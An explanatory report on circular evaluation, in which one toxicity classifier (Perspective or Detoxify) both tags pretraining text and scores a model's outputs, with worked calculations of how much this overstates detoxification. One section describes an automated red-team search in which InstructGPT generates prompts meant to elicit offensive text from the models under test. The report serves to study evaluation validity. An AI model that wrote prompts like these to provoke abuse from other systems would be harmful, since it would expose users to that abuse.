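# Circular evaluation when one toxicity classifier both tags training text and scores outputs

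## What is tagged pretraining, and when is its evaluation circular?

A language model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Much of that text comes from the web and includes insults, threats and slurs, so a model that imitates all of it will sometimes produce them too. Tagged pretraining is one remedy. Developers run a toxicity classifier (a program that rates how likely a text is to be offensive) over the training text and tag each passage as acceptable or not, based on its rating. They train the model on all the tagged text, and later ask it for the kind of text that follows the "acceptable" tag.

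They then need to check whether the output became less toxic, and an easy way is to run a toxicity classifier over it. The evaluation is circular if this is the same classifier that assigned the tags, or a close relative. If the classifier fails to recognise some kind of toxic text, it tags that text "acceptable" in the training data and gives it a low toxicity score in the output.

### From text to score to label

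A toxicity classifier gives a piece of text a score between 0 and 1. Its developers train it on comments that people have labelled, so the score estimates how people would label a new comment. A threshold turns the score into a label. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, a comment that scores 0.62 counts as toxic.

Two classifiers are used often in this research. One is Perspective API, a free online service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Users send text to Jigsaw's servers and get scores back, but they don't get a copy of the model. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. It also lists separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and a few other attributes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers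 that use or study the service, which Jigsaw will shut down at the end of December 2026.

Unitary, a content-moderation company, trained Detoxify on data from three public Jigsaw competitions. The model has open weights, so anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy. Unitary's team explained in Scientific American's *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content* that none of the competition entrants had released a trained model, so Unitary built one to give away.

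Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a toxicity score reflects how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is, so a text scoring 0.7 is not more severely toxic than one scoring 0.5. A crude, unmistakable insult can therefore score higher than a veiled death threat. According to Perspective's explanation, which a user quotes in a GitHub thread about Detoxify, a score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would find the comment toxic.

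Hartmann and colleagues dispute even that reading. Jigsaw normalises the scores against a dataset that is half toxic, a proportion found in almost no real body of text. If 0.8 is the right probability when half of all texts are toxic, the evidence in the text favours "toxic" by four to one. When only 2 texts in 100 are toxic, the same evidence gives odds of 4 × 2/98, or a probability of about 8 per cent.

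### Conditional training, step by step

Researchers usually call the tagging method conditional training, because the model learns to generate text conditional on a tag. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version most relevant to this report, which uses Detoxify as the tagging classifier.

1. Software splits each training document into sentences. Detoxify learned from short comments, so it suits sentences better than whole pages.
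2. Detoxify scores every sentence.
3. A sentence whose toxicity score is low enough gets a "good" tag in front of it, and every other sentence gets a "bad" tag. The cut-off was 0.00056, far below the usual 0.5, so plenty of sentences that nobody would call toxic went into the "bad" group.
4. The model trains on everything, tags included. For a document with sentences x₁ to xₙ, ordinary pretraining maximises log P(x₁, …, xₙ). Conditional training maximises log P(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ), where each c is the tag of the sentence after it. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1 per cent of sentences untagged, which kept the model slightly better at handling ordinary text.
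5. At generation time the user supplies the "good" tag and the model continues from there. The software sets the probability of both tags to zero, so the model cannot emit a "bad" tag halfway through and carry on in that vein.

The training objective doesn't penalise toxic text, so the model still learns to predict insults, but as text that follows the tag "bad". Filtering instead deletes the flagged text, so the model learns nothing from it. A strict filter also discards a lot of data. The strictest one that Welbl and colleagues tried kept only 22 per cent of the documents.

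There are many similar methods. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) had already tagged whole documents as "toxic" or "nontoxic" in *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* and trained an existing model, GPT-2, further on the tagged documents. Korbak and colleagues report that tagging smaller pieces works substantially better. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) insert a single warning tag into harmful passages only. During generation, their software compares possible continuations and favors those after which the model is least likely to produce the warning tag.

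Tags can describe properties other than toxicity. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) prefixes each text with its content type, language, domain and source to make the text easier to predict.

### RealToxicityPrompts and the four usual measures

Most toxicity tests give the model the opening of a sentence and score what comes next. The standard collection of openings is RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues built from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored the sentences with Perspective and drew 25,000 from each quarter of the score range, because a random sample would have contained very little toxic text. Then they cut each sentence in half, used the first half as the prompt, and scored that half separately with Perspective. At a threshold of 0.5, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic and 77,272 as non-toxic.

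In the original test, a model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Perspective scores them all. The test therefore uses Perspective to help select the sentences, sort the prompts and score the continuations. If Perspective fails to detect that a prompt is toxic, the prompt goes in the non-toxic group.

Researchers boil the scores down in four main ways:

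- The mean score is the average over all outputs. Korbak and colleagues report this one, over 4,096 texts that the model generated without any prompt.
- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages those maxima over the prompts.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations reaches the threshold, normally 0.5.
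- The toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that reach the threshold.

An invented example with two prompts, and five continuations each in place of 25, shows how far apart these can lie.

| Prompt | Scores of the continuations | Highest score | Any at 0.5 or above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.65 | 0.65 | Yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.15, 0.30 | 0.30 | No |

The ten scores add up to 1.70, so the mean is 0.17. Expected maximum toxicity is the average of 0.65 and 0.30, or 0.475. One of the two prompts produced a toxic continuation, so the toxicity probability is 0.5. One of the ten continuations was toxic, so the toxic fraction is 0.1.

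If the classifier scored that one toxic continuation 0.49 instead of 0.65, the mean score would fall only slightly, to 0.154, and expected maximum toxicity would fall to 0.395, but toxicity probability and the toxic fraction would both drop to zero. It is also unsettled whether the threshold should be "above 0.5" or "0.5 or above". In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) noticed that the RealToxicityPrompts paper gives one rule and its code applies the other.

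Toxicity probability also depends on the number of continuations sampled per prompt. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's continuations are toxic, whatever the prompt. The chance that at least one of 25 is toxic is 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22 per cent, so the same model can have a toxic fraction of 0.01 and a toxicity probability of 0.22. Similarly, the toxicity probability of 0.48 that Gehman and colleagues found for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts means that about half of the prompts produced at least one toxic continuation, not that half of what GPT-2 wrote was toxic.

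None of these formulas depends on a particular classifier. *UniDetox* (2025) computes expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability from Detoxify scores and gives Perspective results in an appendix. The researcher picks the scorer, so the evaluation can become circular if that scorer also tagged the training text.

### One sentence on its way round the loop

Suppose a classifier gives a toxicity score of 0.0004 to this invented sentence about an invented group: "The valley people make charming guests, but do count the spoons once they've gone." The sentence implies that the whole community steals, and anyone from the valley might well leave the conversation, but it contains no swear words, slurs or threats.

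That is below even the very strict cut-off of 0.00056, so the sentence gets the "good" tag. The model is trained on this sneer and others like it alongside recipes and football reports, all under the same tag, so it learns that such sneers are a normal part of "good" text. Open insults are tagged "bad". When a user later asks for text under the "good" tag, the open insults are mostly gone, but sneers appear about as often as they did in the training text, and perhaps slightly more often, since insults no longer take up part of the output. The model generates a new sneer, about the hill people. The same classifier scores it 0.0004 again, and the published result counts the sentence as clean.

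A strict threshold helps a little. If the sentence had scored 0.04, it would have passed a threshold of 0.5 but failed one of 0.00056. But even a strict threshold misses toxic text that the classifier scores at almost exactly zero, as it would in a real blind spot.

The evaluation can also be circular when the classifier flags harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw's early tests gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". A tagging classifier with that fault puts "bad" in front of such sentences, so the model learns to produce fewer of them under the "good" tag. If the scoring classifier has the same fault, the model's toxicity scores improve because those harmless sentences are missing.

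A circular result is still informative. If the score falls, the model generates less of what the classifier recognises, including open abuse, which is a large part of what people want gone. The score doesn't measure harmful text that the classifier misses. Hartmann and colleagues use the term "circular evaluation" for a broader pattern in which Perspective labelled data and then graded the models built on those labels. Their position paper argues that errors shared by the labelling and the grading become invisible at both stages, but it does not measure how large those errors are.

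Researchers can have a sensible reason to use the same classifier on training text and outputs. Welbl and colleagues filtered their training text with Perspective because it most closely matched the target of their automatic evaluation. That is good engineering if the goal is a low Perspective score. It becomes a problem when researchers use the score to estimate what people would think of the text. Welbl and colleagues also asked human raters.

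Tagging doesn't by itself make an evaluation circular, either. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate the quality of training documents and put its ratings in front of them, then tested the trained models on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the score of a model trained from scratch rose from 35.8 to 50.2. Each problem has a right answer that doesn't depend on the language model that wrote the tags. Toxicity has no such answer key, which is why the choice of scorer matters so much.

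### How closely the two classifiers can be related

Overlap between the tagging classifier and the scoring classifier comes in degrees.

- The same model. Korbak and colleagues scored their toxicity samples with the copy of Detoxify that had tagged the training text. Every blind spot carries over in full.
- Another version of the same model. Jigsaw has retrained Perspective repeatedly, often without notice, as Pozzobon and colleagues describe, so a team that tags in one year and scores in the next may be using two different models under one name. Detoxify has a milder form of the problem: the model card of Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* warns that the copies on the model-sharing site Hugging Face give different results from Unitary's own software. A new version may have lost some of the old blind spots, but an outsider can't tell which.
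- A different model trained on the same data. Welbl and colleagues wanted to avoid using Perspective both to filter a model's outputs and to score them, so they trained a separate filter on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. One of the Detoxify models learned from Civil Comments too. Using one of these to tag and the other to score would look like a cross-check, yet if the original annotators let a certain kind of sneer pass, both models learned to let it pass.
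- A different model taught by the same labeller. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, rate a sample of web text for harm, and trained a small classifier on those ratings to help tag the rest. If someone were to grade the finished model with GPT-4o-mini, the two classifiers would share neither code nor, necessarily, a single training example. They would still share GPT-4o-mini's idea of what counts as harmful.
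- No known link. The two classifiers have different developers, different data and different labellers.

The list runs only roughly from most to least worrying. A thoroughly retrained version of one model could differ more from its predecessor than two separate models trained on the same comments. Classifiers with no known link can also share errors. If two unrelated teams each build a classifier that relies on swear words, both classifiers will miss the remark about the spoons. A scorer counts as an independent check only once somebody has compared its errors with those of the tagging classifier and found little overlap.

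## Which studies scored outputs with the classifier that assigned the tags?

At least four experiments published between 2020 and 2025 scored outputs with the same classifier that had tagged the training text. Three used Perspective for both tasks and one used Detoxify. Most of the models are small and old, so their scores are little guide to how toxic a current model is, but later researchers have copied the test set-ups.

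### "Toxic" and "nontoxic" tags on web text

The oldest case is a small tagging experiment in the RealToxicityPrompts paper. Gehman and colleagues tagged a random sample of about 150,000 web documents and trained GPT-2 on them for three more passes, a method they called attribute conditioning. They tested the model with the "nontoxic" tag in front of every prompt.

RealToxicityPrompts scored continuations with Perspective and almost certainly used it to choose the tags too. The description of the experiment doesn't name the classifier that chose the tags, but elsewhere the paper says that there was far too much text for people to label, so the researchers relied on Perspective. They also released Perspective scores for every document in the collection they sampled from.

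The paper doesn't give the cut-off for the tags either. Elsewhere it counts a document as toxic at a score of 0.5 or more, and only 2.1 per cent of the collection scores that high. If the same cut-off was used for the tags, only about 3,150 of the 150,000 documents were tagged "toxic".

| Measure | Prompts | GPT-2 | With tags | Trained further on the least toxic documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected maximum toxicity | None | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
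| | Non-toxic | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| | Toxic | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Toxicity probability | None | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| | Non-toxic | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| | Toxic | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

The tags barely helped. The last column shows results for another method, in which the team trained GPT-2 further on only the 2 per cent of documents with the lowest Perspective scores. That method did much better, though it too used Perspective both to select the training text and to score the outputs.

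Using the same classifier to tag training text and score outputs doesn't guarantee a good score. The model has to learn what the tag means, and if 98 per cent of the documents carry the same tag, it has little to learn from. This explanation is a guess, because it depends on the cut-off, which isn't stated. Tagging whole documents probably didn't help either, because a long, otherwise harmless article can contain one toxic paragraph.

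Gehman and colleagues saw part of the circularity problem. They warned that the toxicity detector's biases limit what anyone can conclude about a detoxification method, and asked whether selecting training data with a biased classifier might have side effects on the model.

### Korbak and colleagues' experiment with Detoxify

The clearest case is the 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues, who state outright that they used the same classifier to tag training text and score outputs. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 3.32 billion tokens from 1.95 million documents sampled from the Pile, a public text collection.

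One model learned in the ordinary way. The others used Detoxify's sentence scores in one of five ways:

- Conditional training put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of each sentence.
- Filtering dropped documents whose sentences had a high average toxicity score.
- Unlikelihood training pushed down the probability of each token in a high-toxicity sentence.
- Two methods from reinforcement learning gave more weight to sentences with low toxicity scores.

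Each model then generated 4,096 texts without a prompt, each 10 to 128 tokens long. The team scored them with "the same scorers that had been used as reward functions during training", which for toxicity means Detoxify.

The ordinary model had a mean toxicity score of 0.0141 and the tagged model 0.0011, a drop of about 92 per cent. If Detoxify had scored every text as either 0 or 1, these means would correspond to about 58 toxic texts out of 4,096 for the ordinary model and 4 or 5 for the tagged model. Measures of the worst outputs, such as the highest score expected in 25 samples, also used Detoxify's scores and fell by roughly a factor of ten.

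Korbak and colleagues argue more broadly that developers should use tags from the start of pretraining rather than add them at the end. To test this, they took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through training and used tags for the rest. Neither matched the model trained with tags throughout.

This comparison is also circular, but it is probably more reliable than the 92 per cent figure. Detoxify tagged the text for all the models, so they all learned from the same wrongly tagged sentences. The gap between them shows how well each one learned Detoxify's distinction between "good" and "bad". The gap would be misleading about real toxicity only if early and late tagging had different effects on the text that Detoxify misjudges.

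Some results don't depend on Detoxify, so its faults don't affect the finding that tagging reduces general ability only slightly. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the ordinary model averaged 72.1 and the tagged model 71.4. The tagged model also did well when the team measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

The errors in the tags and the errors in the results overlap heavily but needn't be identical, because Detoxify scored the training text one sentence at a time and each output whole. In the invented example "The valley people came to dinner. We counted the spoons twice," each sentence is harmless by itself and might well get a "good" tag. A classifier that scores them together has at least a chance of detecting the insult. A rude sentence can also get a lower score when several bland ones surround it.

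The same paper has two other tasks with the same design, which help show when a shared scorer matters. In one, pycodestyle, a program that checks Python code against the language's official style guide, tagged the training code line by line and later graded the code that the models wrote. This is circular but fairly harmless, because the style guide is a list of written rules, most of which a program can check directly. In the other, a detector of names, addresses and similar details tagged text that contained personal information. The detector can miss a name, but people would mostly agree that it had. Toxicity is the hardest of the three, because people often disagree about whether a particular remark is toxic.

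Korbak and colleagues also mention that follow-up work on Google's PaLM 2 got good toxicity results with tags on only a fraction of the pretraining data.

### Detoxify's part in the settings and the adversarial test

Detoxify had two further roles in this study that are easy to overlook.

The team first used Detoxify scores to choose the cut-off between "good" and "bad". Almost any value was possible, so they tried several and compared the Detoxify scores of the model's outputs, together with the distance from GPT-3. They chose 0.00056 partly because it produced low Detoxify scores. This kind of selection favours whichever cut-off best suits Detoxify, including its mistakes, even if people would judge another cut-off equally good.

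Detoxify also steered the adversarial test, in which an automated attacker looked for prompts that would make the models write something offensive. The attacker was InstructGPT, a language model from OpenAI. It started from a pool of difficult prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had singled out because they led model after model to write text with a Perspective score of 0.9 or more. Each round then went like this:

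1. The model under test wrote 512 responses to each new prompt. Detoxify scored them, and the average became the prompt's score, u.
2. The software drew four prompts from the pool at random, with a strong preference for high scores. A prompt's chance of selection was proportional to e^(u/0.1).
3. InstructGPT saw those four as examples and wrote more prompts of the same kind, which went into the pool.

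There were ten rounds, and the team repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model.

Under the formula in step 2, a prompt with an average score of 0.3 is e³, or about 20, times as likely to be drawn as an example as a prompt with a score of zero. Suppose one prompt reliably elicits sneers about the valley people, and Detoxify scores those sneers near zero. That prompt will hardly ever be drawn, so InstructGPT will write few others like it. The search therefore favours prompts that elicit abuse Detoxify detects over prompts that elicit abuse it misses.

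The top prompts are consistent with this. Against the ordinary model, they were strings of swear words, and the responses scored an average of 0.96. Against the tagged model, they were open insults such as "You're so stupid, you", and the responses scored an average of 0.16. The team had also tuned parts of the procedure, such as the number of examples, to get the highest possible Detoxify scores from the ordinary model.

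The test was still worth running. Scores kept rising over the ten rounds with no clear plateau, even for the tagged model, and Korbak and colleagues concluded that an attacker could still exploit all their models. A failure on a test like this is informative because Detoxify detected abuse in the responses, but a good result is weaker evidence because the attacker hardly looked for the kinds of abuse that Detoxify can't detect.

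### Perspective's tags on larger models

Also in 2023, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA ran a similar experiment with Perspective on models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, they cut their training text into passages of 2,000 tokens, scored each with Perspective, and tried two kinds of tag. MEDA tags were lines such as "toxicity: 0.1", and INST tags were plain English sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post."

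They tagged passages as toxic at a score of 0.5 or more and as non-toxic below 0.1. They left passages with scores in between unchanged, along with a random tenth of those that qualified for an INST tag. About 31 per cent of the passages ended up with a non-toxic INST tag, about 4 per cent with a toxic one, and 65 per cent with none.

Perspective scored the continuations of all 100,000 or so prompts in RealToxicityPrompts. Putting the non-toxic sentence in front of each prompt reduced toxicity probability from 0.37 to 0.14 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the longer training run, and from 0.35 to 0.11 in the 8.3-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the benefit came from asking for non-toxic text. Without the sentence, the tagged 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 0.34, slightly worse than the 0.31 of a model trained on filtered text.

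The score also improved as the team used more tags. In a model with 357 million parameters, toxicity probability started at 0.36 and fell to 0.23 when 11 per cent of the eligible non-toxic passages had their tag, 0.16 at 50 per cent and 0.15 at 90 per cent. We would expect this trend whether the tags teach a model to avoid toxic text or only text that Perspective rates as toxic, and a Perspective score can't distinguish between these explanations.

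The NVIDIA team considered using human raters but decided against it because an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.97 between Perspective scores and human ratings. That correlation may not be enough to justify the decision.

- Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves and found a correlation of only 0.65 with Perspective's scores. The level of agreement evidently depends a lot on the texts and on how the comparison is done.
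- Tagging mainly removes the toxic text that the classifier recognises, so agreement on ordinary outputs may not carry over to the outputs of a tagged model.

Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that Perspective is biased against marginalised communities and that wrong scores would make their tags less effective. They don't discuss how the same wrong scores would affect the evaluation.

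The evaluation may be less circular than it looks, because Perspective may not have scored most of the training text. Hartmann and colleagues, citing a study of a cybercrime forum, report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit its documentation didn't mention. A passage of 2,000 tokens has perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so if the limit applied when the NVIDIA team collected its scores, each tag depended on roughly the first twentieth of the passage. A passage with toxic text further down could then get a non-toxic tag, even if Perspective would have scored that text as toxic. The evaluation could detect these errors, because the continuations had at most 20 tokens and Perspective scored them in full. The whole documents in the 2020 experiment would have had the same problem.

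### A second test of the NVIDIA tags

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained new models of about a billion parameters with both kinds of tag, as a comparison for their own method. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts and on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups. Perspective again supplied both the tags and the final scores, which run from 0 to 100.

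| Model | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on clean text | 41.40 | 31.15 |
| MEDA tags | 22.02 | 28.32 |
| INST tags | 18.99 | 30.09 |
| 10 per cent 4chan text, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 |

With INST tags the score fell by 54 per cent on ToxiGen but by only 3 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts, where the NVIDIA team had reported large gains. The two teams used different measures and different training text, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Their tagging methods may also have differed. Li and colleagues say they put Perspective's exact value into the MEDA tags, whereas the NVIDIA team rounded values to 0.1 or 0.5 and found that exact values worked much worse.

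The biggest improvement is on ToxiGen, where Perspective scores are least reliable. ToxiGen's creators designed it around implicit hate speech, meaning hostility without slurs or swearing, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses implicit hate. The tagged models may have written less hostile text about the groups in the prompts, or they may have dropped the crude language and kept the hostility.

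The last row of the table shows the method that Li and colleagues favour. They added posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, to the training text so that the model would form a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which they could then suppress as it generated text. They chose the toxic text by its source, not by its Perspective score.

The circularity strengthens the team's case in this comparison. The tagged models had learned from Perspective's labels, which should give them an advantage when Perspective does the scoring, but they still did worse. Perspective also had some influence on the winning method, because the team chose 10 per cent 4chan text as the amount that gave the lowest scores.

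### Tags that no classifier assigned

A model can also get a better toxicity score without tags from a classifier. The method in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) conditions the model on the web address that a text came from. For their toxicity test, the researchers copied the set-up of Korbak and colleagues, including Detoxify as the scorer, but replaced the "good" tag with "en.wikipedia.org", in effect asking for the sort of text that appears on Wikipedia.

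The toxicity score was significantly lower than an ordinary model's. The ordinary model also improved when given the address, but by less.

The score still misses any toxicity that Detoxify fails to detect. But Detoxify wasn't used to choose which texts carried the Wikipedia address, so the model couldn't learn Detoxify's mistakes from the tags. This makes the result easier to interpret than an equal drop in a study that used Detoxify for tagging. It also suggests that at least part of the improvement in circular studies is real, since asking the model for a cleaner kind of text lowers the score even when the scoring classifier didn't assign the tags.

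### How common is the loop?

Hartmann and colleagues believe that the problem affects the whole field. They argue that researchers used Perspective scores as labels for datasets and for methods of controlling what a model writes, then trained models on those labels and tested them against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. By their account, Perspective then scored the resulting language models. They conclude that no tool should both label training data and grade the models built from it.

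Their list of methods whose training labels came from Perspective includes DExperts, but human annotators labelled its training data. DExperts adjusts a language model's choice of each word using two other models, one trained on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) took those comments from a public Jigsaw competition. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators had marked it so, and as non-toxic if none had.

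Perspective did score the outputs, and toxicity probability fell from 0.520 to 0.128 with the largest helper model. People also compared outputs. The labels and the scorer are related because Jigsaw ran the competition and built Perspective, so both may well reflect some of the same assumptions about what counts as toxic. But this link is weaker than the one Hartmann and colleagues describe.

One of the rival methods in the same paper used Perspective both to select training text and to score outputs. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on the 2 per cent of web documents with the lowest Perspective scores, as Gehman and colleagues had done. The resulting model had a toxicity probability of 0.360. The method that learned from human labels had a lower toxicity probability, even though Perspective scored both methods.

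As evidence of how far the tool has spread, Hartmann and colleagues offer a survey of the literature. They searched three databases, read the relevant passages of 397 papers, and sorted those that used Perspective by the purpose it served. Leaving aside 18 papers that criticise the tool, they counted 223:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| As a baseline for other toxicity detectors | 83 |
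| To measure toxicity in social science research | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |

The first author assigned the categories by hand. A language model given the same passages assigned the same category about 80 per cent of the time, and the team checked the full papers wherever the two differed.

These figures show that Perspective was common in both filtering and evaluation, but not how often the same study used it for both. The four categories add up to 223, so each paper appears in only one. The survey lists the 2021 detoxification study by Welbl and colleagues as an example of filtering, although that team also scored its outputs with Perspective. Any number of the 29 filtering papers, and some of the 61 evaluation papers, could have used Perspective for both. The survey also covers only Perspective, so it excludes studies that relied on Detoxify,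 like that of Korbak and colleagues.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their claims about the loop rest on qualitative evidence and the literature search. To count the loops, someone would have to record, for each paper, which tool labelled the training text and which scored the results.

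## How far can the shared classifier overstate the drop in toxicity?

If a classifier misses 30 per cent of toxic text, a real 2.6-fold drop in toxicity can look like a tenfold drop, which is roughly what Korbak and colleagues measured. The calculation uses three numbers: the share of text that is truly toxic (p), the classifier's sensitivity (s) and its false-alarm rate (f).

The example below uses invented values of p = 5 per cent, s = 70 per cent and f = 2 per cent, but the sensitivity is realistic. In *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, three of the researchers judged a set of texts by majority vote. Of the texts they judged toxic, Perspective flagged 64 per cent and another classifier, ToxicBert, flagged 65 per cent.

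### A model that learns the tags perfectly

Suppose classifier A tags 100,000 training passages.

| | Tagged "bad" | Tagged "good" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly toxic | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Not toxic | 1,900 | 93,100 | 95,000 |
| Total | 5,400 | 94,600 | 100,000 |

Classifier A flags 5.4 per cent of the text, more than the 5 per cent that is toxic, because its 1,900 false alarms outnumber its 1,500 misses.

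Now suppose that the model learns to reproduce the "good" text exactly. Classifier A flags none of the output, so the measured toxicity is zero. But 1,500 of the 94,600 "good" passages are toxic, so the true rate is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)] = 0.015 / 0.946, or about 1.59 per cent.

Developers could get the same result without tags by generating text with an ordinary model, discarding everything that classifier A flags, and scoring the rest with classifier A. The score would be zero no matter how much toxic text classifier A had missed.

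### A tenfold drop on paper

Real models don't learn the tags perfectly, so we assume that classifier A still flags 0.54 per cent of the outputs, a tenth of the original 5.4 per cent. We also assume that the flagged outputs resemble the flagged training text, about 65 per cent of which was toxic, and that the unflagged outputs resemble the unflagged training text.

Classifier A flags 540 of 100,000 outputs, and about 350 of the 540 are toxic. Another 1,577 toxic outputs are among the 99,460 it passes (1.59 per cent). The total is 1,927, a true rate of about 1.93 per cent. Toxicity has therefore fallen 2.6-fold, rather than tenfold as published.

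The size of the distortion depends mostly on sensitivity. The next table keeps p and f the same and again assumes a tenfold measured drop.

| Sensitivity | True rate afterwards | True drop | Largest possible true drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.76% | 1.3-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 50% | 2.85% | 1.8-fold | 1.9-fold |
| 70% | 1.93% | 2.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 90% | 0.98% | 5.1-fold | 9.4-fold |

The last column is for a model that has learned the tags perfectly. When toxic text and false alarms are both rare, the limit on the real drop is close to 1/(1 − s). If the classifier misses half of all toxic text, for example, the real drop can't go beyond about twofold, even though the measured drop can grow without limit.

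### Why the standard correction fails

Epidemiologists have long had a way to correct for an imperfect test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. The share of texts that a classifier flags is sp + f(1 − p), the toxic texts it catches plus its false alarms. Solving for p gives

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f).

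In one of their examples, 5.3 per cent of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. After correction for the test's error rates, the estimated prevalence was 2.4 per cent.

The formula works on the training text, where (5.4 − 2)/0.68 gives the correct 5 per cent. On the tagged model's outputs it gives (0.54 − 2)/0.68, or about −2.1 per cent. A classifier with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate should flag about 2 per cent of the outputs even if none are toxic, so a reading of 0.54 per cent looks impossible.

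Classifier A's error rates have changed because the model's outputs have changed. Tagging removed most of the toxic text that the classifier detects and left nearly all of the toxic text that it misses. The classifier now detects only 350 of the 1,927 toxic outputs, a sensitivity of about 18 per cent. Its false-alarm rate has also fallen, from 2 per cent to about 0.19 per cent, because the model writes less of the harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. With the new error rates the formula gives 1.93 per cent again, but a researcher could measure those rates only with human labels on the new outputs.

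Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for language models that grade other models' answers. They show that, unlike several rival methods, it remains unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the human-labelled sample and the test. Their proof assumes that the grader has the same error rate on correct answers in both sets, and the same error rate on incorrect answers in both sets. They justify this on the grounds that the grader and its instructions stay the same. The classifier in a circular toxicity study also stays the same, but the assumption fails because training has selected the text according to that classifier's errors.

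A negative rate at least warns the researcher that something is wrong, but setting negative estimates to zero removes that warning. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study that used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, did this. That study had no tagging loop, and the rule is sensible when chance pushes a small estimate below zero. In the toxicity example, the same rule would lead the researcher to report that the model writes no toxic text, when nearly 2 per cent of its output is toxic.

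A smaller measured drop can be more misleading, because the corrected figure looks believable. Suppose the flagged rate only halves, from 5.4 to 2.7 per cent. By the same reasoning as before, the true rate is 3.29 per cent, a 1.5-fold drop. The correction gives 1.03 per cent, which suggests an almost fivefold drop and overstates the improvement even more than the uncorrected score does.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure with real data. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's, but when a third model, Mistral Large, graded the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower. When Fiedler corrected both scores with a single set of error rates, Gemma's score was 33 points lower.

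The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Fiedler measures this ability with Youden's J, which equals s − f, the denominator of the correction, and was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Classifier A's J falls from 0.68 on ordinary text to 0.18 on the tagged model's outputs, so comparing the two models with one set of error rates carries the same risk.

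If the classifier flags nothing, the correction cannot estimate the true rate, because the formula returns the same number whatever that rate is. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an automated quality check on an agent that takes food and drink orders. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The language model that scored the conversations had often recorded the defects, but nobody had connected its scores to the pass-or-fail decision. This cause differs from a blind spot in a classifier, but a flagged rate of zero affects the correction in the same way.

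### Scoring with a second classifier

Suppose the researchers score the outputs with classifier B, which they did not use for tagging. B has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as classifier A, but its errors are independent of A's. If A misses a toxic passage, B still has a 70 per cent chance of catching it. Likewise, B's chance of flagging a harmless passage is the same whether or not A flags it.

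Classifier B catches 70 per cent of the 1,927 toxic outputs, about 1,349, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 98,073 harmless ones, about 1,961. It therefore flags 3.31 per cent of the outputs, compared with 5.4 per cent of the ordinary text. That is only a 1.6-fold drop. The uncorrected score now understates the improvement because most of what classifier B flags is harmless, and tagging with classifier A hardly reduces those false alarms. This time the correction recovers the true rate, since (3.31 − 2)/0.68 gives 1.93 per cent.

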